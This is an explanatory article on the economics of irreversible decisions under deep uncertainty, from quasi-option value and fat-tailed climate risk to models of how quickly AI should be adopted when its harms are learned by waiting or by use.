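# Committing to or pausing an irreversible technology when its costs cannot be estimated

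## What makes an estimate impossible to complete, and a decision irreversible?

Some steps in technology, industry and land use cannot be undone at an acceptable cost. For example, a released organism can spread, a species can die out, and a gas can stay in the air for centuries. Governments and firms usually estimate the gains and losses before deciding on a large project, but for these steps they often lack one of the figures, and sometimes no study could produce it in time. They can then commit, which means taking the irreversible step, or pause, which means waiting for a time while keeping the ability to take it later. Economists developed most of the theory of this choice by studying cases from nature conservation and climate change. In the 2020s, developers and governments have faced the same choice about advanced AI.

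The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, describes a forest that can be either preserved or cleared for farming. Crop yields are fairly easy to predict, but the value of the standing forest is hard to predict because nobody has screened many of its species, and one of them might carry very valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest may destroy that information permanently.

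Cost-benefit analysis is the usual tool for such a choice. The analyst adds up the expected gains and losses of each option in one unit, normally money, and compares the totals. If an outcome is uncertain, the analyst multiplies the value of each possibility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected value. Suppose the farmland is worth 100 for certain, and the forest is worth 300 if it holds a valuable species and 40 if it does not. With a 1 in 10 chance of such a species, preserving the forest has an expected value of 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 40 = 66, so clearing it is better. With a 1 in 2 chance, the expected value is 170, so preserving it is better. The owner cannot complete this calculation because nobody knows the probability that the forest holds such a species.

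### Four reasons for a missing figure

The simplest reason is that nobody has done the study. Botanists could survey the forest in a few seasons, and the owner would then have at least a rough probability. This is ordinary unfinished work, and the remedy is to weigh the cost of finishing it against the use of the answer. The OECD chapter ties the case for waiting to this condition: delay can improve the decision if further information can remove the ignorance, and it gains nothing if the ignorance will remain. (Economists call the gain from waiting to learn "quasi-option value".)

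In other cases, the study cannot be finished before the decision is due. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) observed that research on the damage from climate change was crude, covered mainly rich countries, and rarely went beyond 2.5°C of warming. More research would have filled part of that gap, but it could not have measured the damage at 10°C, because there is no such world to examine and warming on that scale would take centuries, while the decisions on emissions fall now. An estimate is incompletable when no available study can supply the missing figure before the decision must be made. If the deadline moves, the estimate may become possible to complete, so it is worth asking who set the deadline and whether it is real.

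The standard account of what is left when no study can help comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know the probabilities, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting, as when an insurer counts house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to be counted with them. People can still assign a probability to such a case, but they have no record of frequencies to base it on.

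Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg showed with two urns that people treat these situations differently. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A player wins a prize for drawing the colour of his choice. Many of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but preferred to draw from the known urn in either case. No single probability fits that pattern. Somebody who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to believe that the chance of red in the other urn is below one half. Preferring the known urn for black implies the same about black, yet the two chances must add up to one. Researchers still dispute whether the players were making a mistake or being sensibly cautious, and the answer matters to anyone who wants a rule for choosing without probabilities.

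Economists have since split Knight's category further. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes risk within a model, ambiguity about how much weight each of several models deserves, and misspecification, meaning that all the models may have unidentified flaws. It connects ambiguity and misspecification with "deep uncertainty", a state in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. Using a simplified climate model, Barnett and colleagues considered one source of uncertainty at a time to see which mattered most for policy. Uncertainty over when a clean energy technology would succeed mattered most, ahead of uncertainty over warming or damage. So it is sometimes possible to find out which missing figure matters most without being able to estimate it.

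A third gap can lie in the list of outcomes itself. Ellsberg's urn does not have this gap, since the player at least knows that every ball is red or black. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they could test whether the new gases burned or poisoned people, and the gases did well on both tests. But nobody had identified damage to the ozone layer as a possible harm until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the mechanism in 1974. An analyst in 1930 could not have assigned that harm any probability, because it was not on the list of outcomes. Some gaps of this sort are only partial. Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, noted that most climate models of the time left out the possible release of methane from the sea floor, although scientists knew of the deposits and thought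 they held about as much carbon as all other fossil fuels combined.

### When the sum does not settle

The last reason is the strangest. The analyst has listed the outcomes and given each a probability, and the addition still fails.

As an analyst adds worse disasters to a list, whether the total expected loss stays bounded depends on how fast the probabilities fall compared with how fast the losses rise. If each disaster is twice as bad as the one before and a quarter as likely, it adds half as much to the expected loss, so the total never exceeds twice the first disaster's contribution (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2). If each is instead half as likely, every disaster adds the same amount, and the total keeps growing for as long as the analyst keeps listing them, even if no single disaster is likely.

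If a distribution has a thin tail, as the normal bell curve does, the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster with their size, whereas in a fat-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto, it falls only as a power of their size. Weitzman fitted one curve of each type to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. He chose both to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

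| Chance of warming of at least | 3°C | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C | 12°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail (Pareto) | 50% | 15% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Thin tail (normal) | 50% | 15% | 2% | 0.00007% | 0.00000003% |

At 10°C the curves differ by a factor of 20,000, and the first two columns give no basis for choosing between them. The inputs are outdated, since they are based on the 2007 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, but that doesn't determine the shape of the tail.

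In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that a lack of evidence for the fat curve does not justify using the thin one, because ignorance about a thin tail produces a fat one. His argument starts with how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. That unit is worth more if the people who receive it are poor. In the standard formula, its value varies as C^(−η), where C is future consumption relative to today's and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving future consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

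Now let the logarithm of C follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread s. If the analyst knows s, the expected worth of the extra unit is exp(−δ − ημ + ½η²s²), where δ is the rate at which people discount the future simply for being later. This is finite, and economists often use formulas like it. If the analyst must instead infer s from a limited number of observations, averaging over its possible values turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. Far into the bad tail, the worth of an extra unit grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power law. The exponential growth outweighs the falling probability for any finite number of observations, so the expected worth is infinite.

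Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". Since nobody would give up everything today for one unit in the future, he put a floor under consumption and tied it to what a society would pay to lower the probability of its own end. This is a larger version of the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what individuals pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If the society-wide value is 100 times consumption per head and η is 2, the floor is 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The final form of the theorem is that the amount worth giving up today for one future unit grows without limit as this value does. An analyst can therefore get a finite answer, but it depends on the value of a civilisation, for which there is no good estimate.

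Nordhaus replied that the result depends on two conditions, neither of which is obviously true. The first is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption nears zero. He pointed out that, if this were so, the world would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

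Nordhaus's second condition is that the tail is fat enough. He assumed that the probability density near a low level of consumption c shrinks as c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected worth of an extra unit of consumption is then finite whenever risk aversion, η, is less than k + 1. To find a realistic k, he collected data on falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the worst falls. His estimates of k ran from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. With k = 3, risk aversion would have to reach 4 for the expected worth to become infinite, and Weitzman had used 2.

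That refutes the claim that fat tails always produce an infinite loss, but it does less to answer the worry behind the claim. Weitzman's tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes it fatter than any in Nordhaus's family of distributions, and he justified it by arguing that past disasters reveal little about events far outside experience. A collapse in one country, while the rest of the world can still trade and send aid, is weak evidence about a collapse everywhere. Nordhaus also used ice-core data to argue for an upper limit on climate sensitivity of around 12°C, but a limit on temperature does not limit the damage. As Weitzman noted, the standard damage formula of the time implied that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19%. With growth of 2% a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. This reassuring result depends on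 a formula that its makers never meant for such temperatures.

In the same article, Weitzman called infinity a "side show". His main concern was robustness, because the answer changes with details that nobody can check. Nordhaus proposed a test for this, using the example of a rule on how far from a fault line people may build. The planner works out the distance for earthquakes that come once in a century, then once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. If the distance settles, the planner can ignore events beyond some level of rarity. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and beyond, there is no best policy. Nordhaus saw no proof that climate change was such a case, though he agreed that rare events are sometimes extremely important. He also noted that the dismal theorem does not include policy. A possible asteroid strike that no programme could prevent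 is equally bad under every option, so it does not affect the comparison between them. Likewise, the tail matters to a choice between committing and pausing only to the extent that the choice changes it.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The word "irreversible" also covers several conditions. A few losses, the usual example being the extinction of a species, are physically final, at least with any technique now in sight. Even here, the OECD chapter recognizes degrees of irreversibility. A cleared primary forest may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology, and somebody may one day recreate extinct species.

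More often, reversal is possible but costs too much, as with carbon dioxide. According to estimates cited by Weitzman, if all emissions stopped when the concentration reached 800 parts per million, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industry. Machines can remove the gas from the air, but not at that scale for a price that any government has been willing to pay. Sulphur dioxide clears quickly once emissions stop, so waiting to see how bad things get is a reasonable plan for that type of pollutant. Investments can also be irreversible. A fishing fleet is of little use for anything except fishing, so its owners cannot recover their money if the fish stocks fail.

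The third condition depends on people. A step becomes irreversible gradually, as users and institutions adapt to it, and often nobody can name the day it happened. Eastern Japan has electricity at 50 hertz and western Japan at 60 because Tokyo and Osaka bought generators from different foreign makers in the 1890s. Either city could have switched at little cost when it made the purchase. A single frequency is still physically possible, but generators, factories and safety rules have since been built around each of the two. A technology that passes every test of reversibility at launch may therefore be hard to reverse ten years later.

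Pausing can also cause irreversible losses. A pause is nearly reversible for the forest owner, who loses a season or two of crops and can still clear the land afterwards. But if a new medicine could prevent 1,000 deaths a month, six more months of trials would mean 6,000 preventable deaths if the medicine works, and later approval would not bring those patients back. Some models of advanced AI count deaths during a delay in the same way. A pause can also use up the time available to act. A spacecraft can push an asteroid off course only while the asteroid is still far away, so waiting past that point has the same effect as refusing the mission. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy involves permanent losses on both sides, because people can recover neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate they lose while waiting for better science.

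A missing cost estimate does not support either committing or pausing until someone has examined what each option would make permanent. The decision-maker has to choose what to do now and, separately, whether to keep analysing. They can commit and continue studying, or pause for years without any study that could change the answer.

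## How much is it worth to wait before a step that cannot be undone?

If a government expects to know more in five years, the usual comparison of expected values makes an irreversible step look better than it is. Arrow and Fisher showed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Replacing an uncertain quantity with its average is harmless only if everything has to be decided today. If part of the decision can wait, the government could commit after good news and decline after bad news, but an analyst who uses the average assumes the same action in both cases. Claude Henry published the same result in 1974 and called it the "irreversibility effect".

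### A two-period example

Suppose a government can release a technology now or one period later, and can never withdraw it. Releasing it now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the technology brings 100 if it is safe (probability 0.6) and −120 if it is harmful (probability 0.4). Without discounting, the expected value of releasing it now is 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 22. Never releasing it is worth 0, so release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

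If the government pauses, it loses the 10 from the first period. But if it will know by the second period whether the technology is safe, it will then release a safe technology and drop a harmful one, so pausing is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. That is 38 more than committing now.

If the government pauses and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble one period later, worth 60 − 48 = 12. It would still release the technology, but would have given up 10 by waiting. Pausing with learning is worth 60, so the learning adds 60 − 12 = 48, which is the quasi-option value. It equals 0.4 × 120, the expected harm the government avoids by learning when to decline the technology.

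In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain quasi-option value as a correction, like a tax on development. An analyst who ignores learning values committing at 22 and pausing at 12, so she commits. If she subtracts the quasi-option value of 48 from the value of committing, it falls to −26, and pausing is better by 38, which is the correct difference.

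In this example, 48 is also the largest first-period gain worth giving up to learn. If immediate release brought 60 instead of 10, committing would be worth 72 and pausing 60. The government should then release the technology, even though the quasi-option value is still 48. Arrow and Fisher had been clear that irreversibility lowers the net benefit of a step without ruling it out. The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net gain from pausing, which can be negative, as it is here (60 − 72 = −12).

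The value of pausing depends on how far apart the outcomes are, as well as on their average. Suppose a safe technology brought 200 and a harmful one −270. The average is still 12, so committing now is still worth 22, but pausing and learning which kind it is would now be worth 0.6 × 200 = 120. Tewari (2026), who works at an investment firm, proves a general version of this in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a theoretical model of companies adopting AI. Spreading out the possible quality of future AI systems while keeping the mean the same never lowers the value of waiting and doesn't change the value of deploying immediately.

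### Two quantities called option value

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a related idea standard in business with *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treated an investment opportunity like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Their option value is the best result when one can either act now or wait, learn more and then decide, minus the best result when the choice is now or never. In the example, that is 60 − 22 = 38.

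Fisher argued in 2000 that the Dixit-Pindyck value was the same as quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that it was not, and Traeger worked out the general relation in *What's the Option?* (2013). Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already paused. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of pausing to someone who will learn, so the loss from pausing is subtracted. Here the government loses 10 by pausing, so the quasi-option value is 48 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 48 − 10 = 38.

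The table gives both quantities for the original example, for the version with a larger immediate gain, and for a third version in which a harmful technology causes a loss of 200 instead of 120.

| | Original | Immediate gain of 60 | Loss of 200 if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 22 | 72 | −10 |
| Pause and learn | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pause without learning | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 48 | 48 | 60 |
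| Dixit-Pindyck value | 38 | 0 | 60 |
| Best choice now | Pause | Commit | Pause |

The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use as a rule, because pausing is better whenever it is positive. If it is zero, the analyst commits if the expected net value is positive. To use quasi-option value, she also needs what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. She should commit only if the expected net value of committing exceeds the sum of the two. In the original example, the quasi-option value is 48 and the simple option value is 12, so the expected net value of 22 is well below their sum of 60. This method takes more work, but it separates the gain from learning from the gain from merely being able to act later.

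Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, also distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision. A government that could not learn would commit and collect 22 rather than pause and collect 12, so the prospect of learning improves its overall result by only 38. Hanemann showed that the value of information sets a bound on quasi-option value, and in this example it is a lower bound.

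These distinctions matter when someone reports an "option value" without saying which one. The OECD manual defines quasi-option value as how much more waiting is worth than the better of developing now and preserving for good. Traeger calls this the Dixit-Pindyck value. Two economists who agree about the example could therefore report different values, 48 and 38, under the same name.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

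A positive expected net value is not enough to justify an irreversible step. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) derived how large that value must be for a project that can start at any time, and Dixit and Pindyck later built on their formula.

Let I be the cost of the project, which nobody can recover once it is spent, and V the present value of its benefits. The firm knows V today, but V changes at random each year with variance σ² and an average trend α. The firm chooses a trigger, V*, and invests as soon as V reaches it, for a profit of V* − I. A higher trigger means a larger profit but a longer wait. With a discount rate r, the profit is worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^β today, where β is the number above 1 that solves ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = r. The trigger that makes this as large as possible is

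V* = β/(β − 1) × I.

The multiplier β/(β − 1) is always greater than 1. In one of McDonald and Siegel's cases, the variance is 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14% a year), the discount rate is 2% and there is no trend. β is then 2, so the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project worth exactly its cost would bring no profit today, but the right to carry it out later is worth 25 cents for each dollar of cost. If the benefits are 1.5 times the cost, investing now would bring a profit of 50 cents per dollar of cost, but the right to wait is worth 56 cents.

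The multiplier is sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the standard deviation to about 28% raises it from 2 to 3.7. If the benefits instead shrink by 5% a year on average, it falls to 1.19, because the firm loses more by waiting. It also falls if the firm might lose the project altogether, perhaps because a rival acts first. McDonald and Siegel found that a yearly chance of such a loss has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. A 10% chance lowers the multiplier to 1.33.

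The two economists also had public projects in mind, and their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. For the canal, the cost I includes both construction and lost recreation. Both V and I change over time, so the planner should build once the ratio V/I is high enough. If the planner could always get the whole cost back, waiting would have no value.

Expected progress can also favour waiting, separately from uncertainty. In Tewari's model, a firm that installs an AI system today captures only part of later improvements unless it pays to rebuild. If running the system early teaches the firm nothing, faster progress favours waiting whenever the probability that adoption will be profitable later exceeds the share of future progress that today's system could absorb. The model leaves out competition between firms, which could reverse the result.

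The factor of 2 should not be applied to a technology whose costs cannot be fully estimated. The firm in McDonald and Siegel's model knows exactly what its project is worth today and how much that value tends to move in a year, while a government deciding on a new organism or an untested way of cooling the climate knows neither. The government can still require the benefits to exceed the costs by some margin, but it cannot use the formula to calculate that margin.

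Few studies have measured how much waiting is worth. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of forest clearance in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest. The effect was small compared with that of more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggested that waiting was worth much more. Researchers estimated that people would want compensation for having the improvement at once instead of taking another year to learn about it, and that this compensation would be more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement in total. The survey had only 158 respondents, who were answering a hypothetical question.

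### When the size of the step can vary

In the examples so far, the decision-maker takes the whole step or none of it. Many decisions are instead about amounts, such as how much forest to clear or how many people should get access to a new drug. Hanemann noted that some conclusions need to be changed for these decisions. Larry Epstein gave the standard condition for them in 1980, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it.

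Let x be the size of the first step, and let p be the probability of safety that the decision-maker will assign after seeing some evidence. J(x, p) is the best expected payoff she can still reach at that point. Epstein studied the slope of J with respect to x, which is how much a slightly larger first step raises or lowers that payoff. Better information moves her later beliefs towards 0 or 1 without changing their average. If the slope is a concave function of p (its graph bends downwards), this spread lowers the average slope, so the prospect of learning makes the best first step smaller. If the slope is convex (its graph bends upwards), the prospect of learning makes the best first step larger.

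The two-period example meets the condition for a smaller step. After release, the expected later payoff is 100p − 120(1 − p), or 220p − 120, which is a straight line. After a pause, it is the larger of 220p − 120 and 0, which bends upwards at p = 0.545. The effect of release on the later payoff is the first minus the second, which bends downwards. The same is true of any all-or-nothing irreversible step of this form, whatever the numbers.

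Epstein also described a case in which the prospect of learning can lead someone to keep fewer possibilities open. A person divides her wealth over three periods and will learn, at the start of the second, what return her savings will earn from then on. Saving more in the first period keeps more possibilities open. If she readily accepts high consumption in one period as compensation for low consumption in another, the prospect of learning makes her save more, so that she can take advantage of a good return. But if she mainly wants to avoid low consumption in any period, it makes her save less. Once she knows the return, she can divide her wealth better between the last two periods, so she doesn't need to set aside as much for them.

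With the usual formula for people's preferences, an expected advance in science can justify less precaution today if risk aversion is above 1. Gollier, Jullien and Treich found the same threshold in a model of precaution published in 2000. Weitzman used a value of 2 for risk aversion (η), which is above this threshold.

Narain and colleagues think the exception is narrow. They show that several of the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect can survive when a condition fails. They also ran simulations of the savings problem in which risk aversion could vary separately from the willingness to accept less in one period for more in another. The exception appeared only when people were unwilling to make that trade, regardless of their risk aversion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up discounted benefits across periods, so it assumes that people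 will make such trades. That assumption is reasonable for a canal but less so for a catastrophe, since few people who fear a famine would accept a richer harvest thirty years later as compensation.

The more flexible choice is not always the smaller one. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm has to choose the size of its factory before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. A small factory leaves the firm free to produce a little or a lot if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise the firm needs a large factory to have that freedom. Narain and colleagues found that the prospect of learning moves the firm towards the more flexible size in both cases, so the analyst has to work out which option is more flexible before applying the rule.

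### Irreversible costs on both sides

The value of waiting is hardest to work out when each option has a permanent effect, as the OECD chapter noted for climate policy. Suppose protection against a threat costs 30, which cannot be recovered, and the threat has a 0.4 probability of being real. Acting now costs 30 for certain. If the government waits to find out whether the threat is real, it pays the 30 only if it is, but by then irreversible damage d has built up. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × (30 + d), which is less than 30 if d is below 45. If d is above 45, acting now has the lower expected cost, even though the government may later learn that it wasted the money.

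In 1996, Charles Kolstad modelled the permanence of greenhouse gas emissions and of spending on equipment to cut them. The permanence of emissions matters to today's choice only if bad news could make people want to take back gas they have already released, because otherwise they could respond well enough by cutting emissions faster. Good news about the climate, however, would immediately make the equipment's owners regret buying it. The prospect of learning can therefore be a reason to start climate policy more slowly. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph reached a similar conclusion in 1997. In their model, the prospect of learning calls for lower emissions today if the limit on taking gas back would matter even without learning. Otherwise, it can call for either higher or lower emissions.

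Both results depend on damage rising smoothly with the amount of gas in the air. If passing some level destroys an ice sheet, cutting emissions faster afterwards will not restore it, so the case for acting early is stronger. If either side of a dispute objects that the other's option is irreversible, it therefore also has to say what later news would make people want to reverse that option, how likely that news is, and how much they would lose by being unable to.

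### Whether anyone will act on the news

The figure of 60 for pausing depends on three assumptions. The first is that the information will arrive during the pause without wider use of the technology, which may never happen. The second is that the decision will still be open when the information arrives. The third is that somebody will act on it, even if they would rather not.

The last assumption, that the decision-maker always stops when stopping is better, is easy to overlook because it is built into the option models. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal questioned it in a 2004 article on business strategy. In Tewari's restatement of their conditions, a series of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a meaningful decision when the time comes. Adner and Levinthal pointed out that managers can often respond to a disappointing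 result by changing the goal or trying another market, so failure is never quite proved and the project continues.

In the two-period example, suppose the government pauses and learns that the technology is harmful, but the chance that it will then decline to release it is only s. Pausing is then worth 12 + 48s, which beats committing now only if s is above 0.21. This threshold is low because pausing gives up only the 10 that immediate release would bring. If immediate release brought 30 instead, s would have to be above 0.63.

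The opposite failure is a pause that nobody lifts. If the government would always drop a harmful technology but would release a safe one only with probability q, pausing is worth 60q. In the original example, committing now is worth 22, so pausing is better only if q is above about 0.37.

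## What if the harms can be learned only by using the technology?

A pause is most useful if people can learn about a technology's effects while nobody is using it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that they could. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, late control also meets political resistance because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed by then.

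Collingridge thought control was still possible. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he recommended technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. He called the cost of correcting a mistake its "control cost". When nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. He studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and found that large units, long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure all made mistakes harder to correct. Using many small units leaves more choices open but gives up economies of scale.

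He also noticed that using a technology can produce misleading evidence. If energy planners expect demand to grow, they build more power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more, and the growth in demand seems to confirm the forecast.

Collingridge generally advised avoiding decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. That helps in choosing a technology, but not in deciding how fast to take the steps. Economists have since modelled that question, and their answers depend on where information about the harms comes from.

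### If waiting is enough to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology has a probability μ of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster has a chance λ of arriving each year. From then on, every sector using the technology causes damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

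As long as no disaster happens, society becomes more optimistic, and μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) a year. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. It falls equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds μλη times what society would lose if a disaster left that sector stuck with the new technology. At first the new technology is hardly better than the old one, so society loses little by waiting. As μ falls and the productivity gap grows, more sectors meet this condition, so adoption is gradual and starts with the sectors that would cause the least damage.

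Adoption also typically speeds up over time, following a convex curve. The most damage a sector could cause and still pass the test is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so it roughly doubles when μ halves. Each further fall in μ therefore lets in more sectors than the last. This reasoning applies to sectors that differ mainly in the damage they could cause. If they differ mainly in how much they would gain, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time instead.

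In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that society discounts the future at 4%. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula gives the following shares of sectors using the new technology along the way.

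| Growth of the new technology | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 0% | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.8% a year | 0.4% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 58% | 100% |

The faster technology starts slightly earlier, because it becomes worth having sooner, but then spreads more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with productivity, so a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Faster growth also raises the present value of a permanent loss, while switching a year earlier still gains only one year's benefit, so avoiding the loss matters more. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first year's value. If it grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times its first year's value.

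This result depends on the discount rate. Using 5% instead of 4% shortens the time to full adoption to about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, so the faster technology is now fully adopted first. The result also holds only if the damages are large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption when the damage is smaller than the new technology's output.

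### If only use reveals the harm

In the example with 2.6% growth, no sector should use the technology for about the first 18 years. During that time, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 9%, although nobody has tried it. Gans questions the assumption that people can learn about the harms without using the technology (*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, 2024; published in *Economic Policy*, 2025). He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which nobody learns anything during a pause.

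His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the level of use as a share of full use, so 40% use gives a 40% chance. Suppose that in each period full use brings a benefit of 10 and, if the technology is harmful, causes damage of 30, with no discounting. If the government could not learn from use, it should use the technology only if the probability of harm is below one third.

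Now suppose the probability of harm is 35% and the government can withdraw the technology. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5. But it also reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, and the government can then keep using it if it is safe, which adds 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. The total is 6, so the government should accept the small expected loss in the first period in order to learn. With these numbers, early use is worthwhile up to a probability of 50%.

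If the government cannot reduce use later, the best first step is smaller. The table shows the best level of use in the first period, as a share of full use. For learning by waiting, it assumes that research has a 50% chance of discovering a real harm during that period.

| | 30% chance of harm, reversible | 30%, irreversible | 35%, reversible | 35%, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
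| Learning by waiting | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning by doing | 100% | 58% | 100% | 46% |

When an irreversible technology has a 30% chance of causing harm, the best policy depends on how the harm can be discovered. If research can reveal it, the government should wait, which is worth 4, compared with 2 for immediate full use. If only use can reveal it, waiting is worth 1, and using the technology at 58% of full scale is worth about 3. Partial use may reveal the harm while part of the economy is still free of it.

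When a technology is irreversible, the prospect of learning by doing can justify more caution. At a 30% chance of harm, it reduces the best first step from 100% to 58%. It increases the first step only for a government that would otherwise have stayed out and is not too pessimistic. With these numbers, the best first step is zero once the chance of harm exceeds about 38%. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, claims that learning by doing reverses the precautionary argument, which is too strong for irreversible technologies.

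### Which harms fit which model

The disagreement is about whether people discover harms faster when the technology is more widely used. Acemoglu and Lensman assume they don't, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They list whether early adoption speeds up learning or increases the risk among the questions for later work. A government may need both models for the same AI system because its harms are discovered in different ways.

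Gans thinks laboratory evidence is reliable when the process being tested works the same way outside the laboratory. Examples include drugs, medical treatments and building materials, which regulators already test before approval. An AI system that reads X-rays fits this pattern, since researchers can compare its answers with known diagnoses. So does a test of whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack.

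Laboratory tests are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. A short study might find that generative AI makes students less motivated, but miss new ways of learning that the technology might give them over a longer time. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a brief test and still change behaviour once everybody uses it. Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption* points out that the replacement of workers is also hard to assess without real deployment. Gans leaves the concentration of economic and political power out of both models, because it is unclear whether either kind of learning would reveal what to do about it.

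Schools are a difficult case for both sides. Acemoglu and Lensman use them as an example of irreversibility, since it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even once they clearly harm learning. Gans uses education as an example of effects that laboratory studies cannot determine. If both are right, adoption in schools is irreversible and its effects can be learned only through use, so the best first step is partial use.

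Gans's model probably overstates how much people learn about a technology's harms by using it. In the model, full use for one period reveals any harm with certainty, but some harms take longer to appear or are hard to trace to their cause. Research in chemistry revealed the ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons, for example, and wider use of refrigerators would not have done so.

Preparation, such as better cybersecurity or support for displaced workers, reduces the damage if the technology turns out badly. This makes it reasonable to adopt sooner when adoption is irreversible and learning happens in the lab. But when adoption is reversible and learning happens by doing, preparation weakens the argument for rushing ahead in order to learn, because learning early would prevent less damage.

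### A limit on speed

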